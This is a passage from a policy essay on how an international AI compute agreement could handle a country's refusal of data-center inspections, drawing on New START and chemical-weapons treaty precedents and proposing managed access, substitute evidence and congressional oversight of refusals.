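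The exception could also let a president abandon the agreement in practice without formally withdrawing. In August 2022 Russia told the United States that it was temporarily exempting its bases from New START inspections. It remained a party to the treaty, but American inspectors could not check its missiles. The State Department found Russia in violation the following January. The United States later withheld data and revoked Russian inspectors' visas, and the inspections never resumed. A president who disliked an AI agreement could do the same by refusing each visit, without asking Congress to repeal anything.

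China would want the same power to refuse inspections. Its government encourages civilian technology companies to work with the military, so it could claim that most of its large data centers have defense customers. American officials could not easily disprove this from outside. If each country refused visits to its most important sites, verification would depend on declarations, satellite images and spying, much of which is possible without an agreement.

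Refusing an inspection would also be more dangerous under an AI agreement than under the chemical treaty. AI Frontiers suggests that a country denied access could respond with export controls, sabotage of chip suppliers or cyberattacks on training runs. The Scher draft allows sabotage and military force against a suspected violation. An American president might refuse a visit to protect a real intelligence program, and China might take the refusal as evidence of a forbidden training run. The agreement therefore needs to specify when a refusal is legitimate and what happens after one.

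### A narrower power to refuse

The exception is safest in the agreement itself. Section 307 put American law in conflict with a treaty that barred reservations to its main articles, and in Condition 17 the Senate advised negotiators not to accept such a bar in future treaties. An AI agreement could either define a limited security exception or let each country attach one openly when it joins. The other side could then decide whether to accept the exception before inspections began, as the IAEA did with the American exclusion in the Additional Protocol.

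Managed access could work for most shared buildings. At the Virginia campus, inspectors could visit the commercial halls normally while the company covered any labels that identified government customers. In the locked hall, American staff with security clearances could remove the data drives, then let inspectors count the chips and look at the cables. Inspectors could receive power readings a month late so the readings would not reveal a current operation. Some rooms may be too secret even for this, and the agency could move the work done there to a separate building that the government listed in advance.

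Such a building would still need some checks. At the efficiency the Scher draft assumes, 5,000 H100s would pass the draft's limit on training runs in about two and a half days, and even 500 would take less than a month. Even a small allowance of secret chips would therefore leave room for a violation. One remedy is to connect the chips with slow cables and have inspectors check the cables before the agency moves in. That would make large-scale training harder, but inspectors would have to trust that nobody replaced the cables later. The agreement could also cap the number of chips each country keeps in these buildings, which would at least limit how much forbidden training it could do there.

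For other refusals, the government should have to offer substitute evidence within a few days. It might supply electricity records, let inspectors visit the site's power station, or have a secure computer at another location repeat a commercial training run. The best substitute depends on what inspectors suspect. Electricity records can show that a supposedly empty building uses very little power, but they are much less useful for a busy one.

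A limit on the number of refusals is easy to exploit on its own. Suppose a country declares 100 large sites, inspectors choose 20 different ones at random each year, and the government may refuse one visit a year. If the government is cheating at only one site, inspectors have a one-in-five chance of choosing that site in any year. The government can save its refusal for that visit, so inspectors never see the evidence. The rule should therefore also let inspectors return to a refused site within, say, 30 days, and bar the government from refusing that site again.

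Refusing should also have a consequence that both sides know in advance. The agreement could require the owner to switch off the site's chips until inspectors had visited or accepted other evidence. This would discourage casual refusals, but it would also punish commercial customers for the president's decision, and Congress might have to compensate them. A shutdown would not suit a hall that an intelligence agency needs every day, which is another reason to separate such work from commercial computing. A refusal that the agreement allows should not automatically lead to sabotage or force.

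Congress could make the president personally responsible for each decision to refuse an inspection. Condition 5 of the 1997 resolution is a useful model. It let the director of central intelligence waive certain safeguards when sharing American intelligence with the OPCW, but only case by case, with a written certification to congressional committees that the waiver served vital national security interests. The director could not delegate the decision. A similar rule for AI would require the president to explain every refusal to the intelligence committees and say why managed access would not work. Section 307 requires neither. The rule would add little delay, and it would make it harder for a president to gradually abandon the inspections through repeated refusals without Congress noticing.
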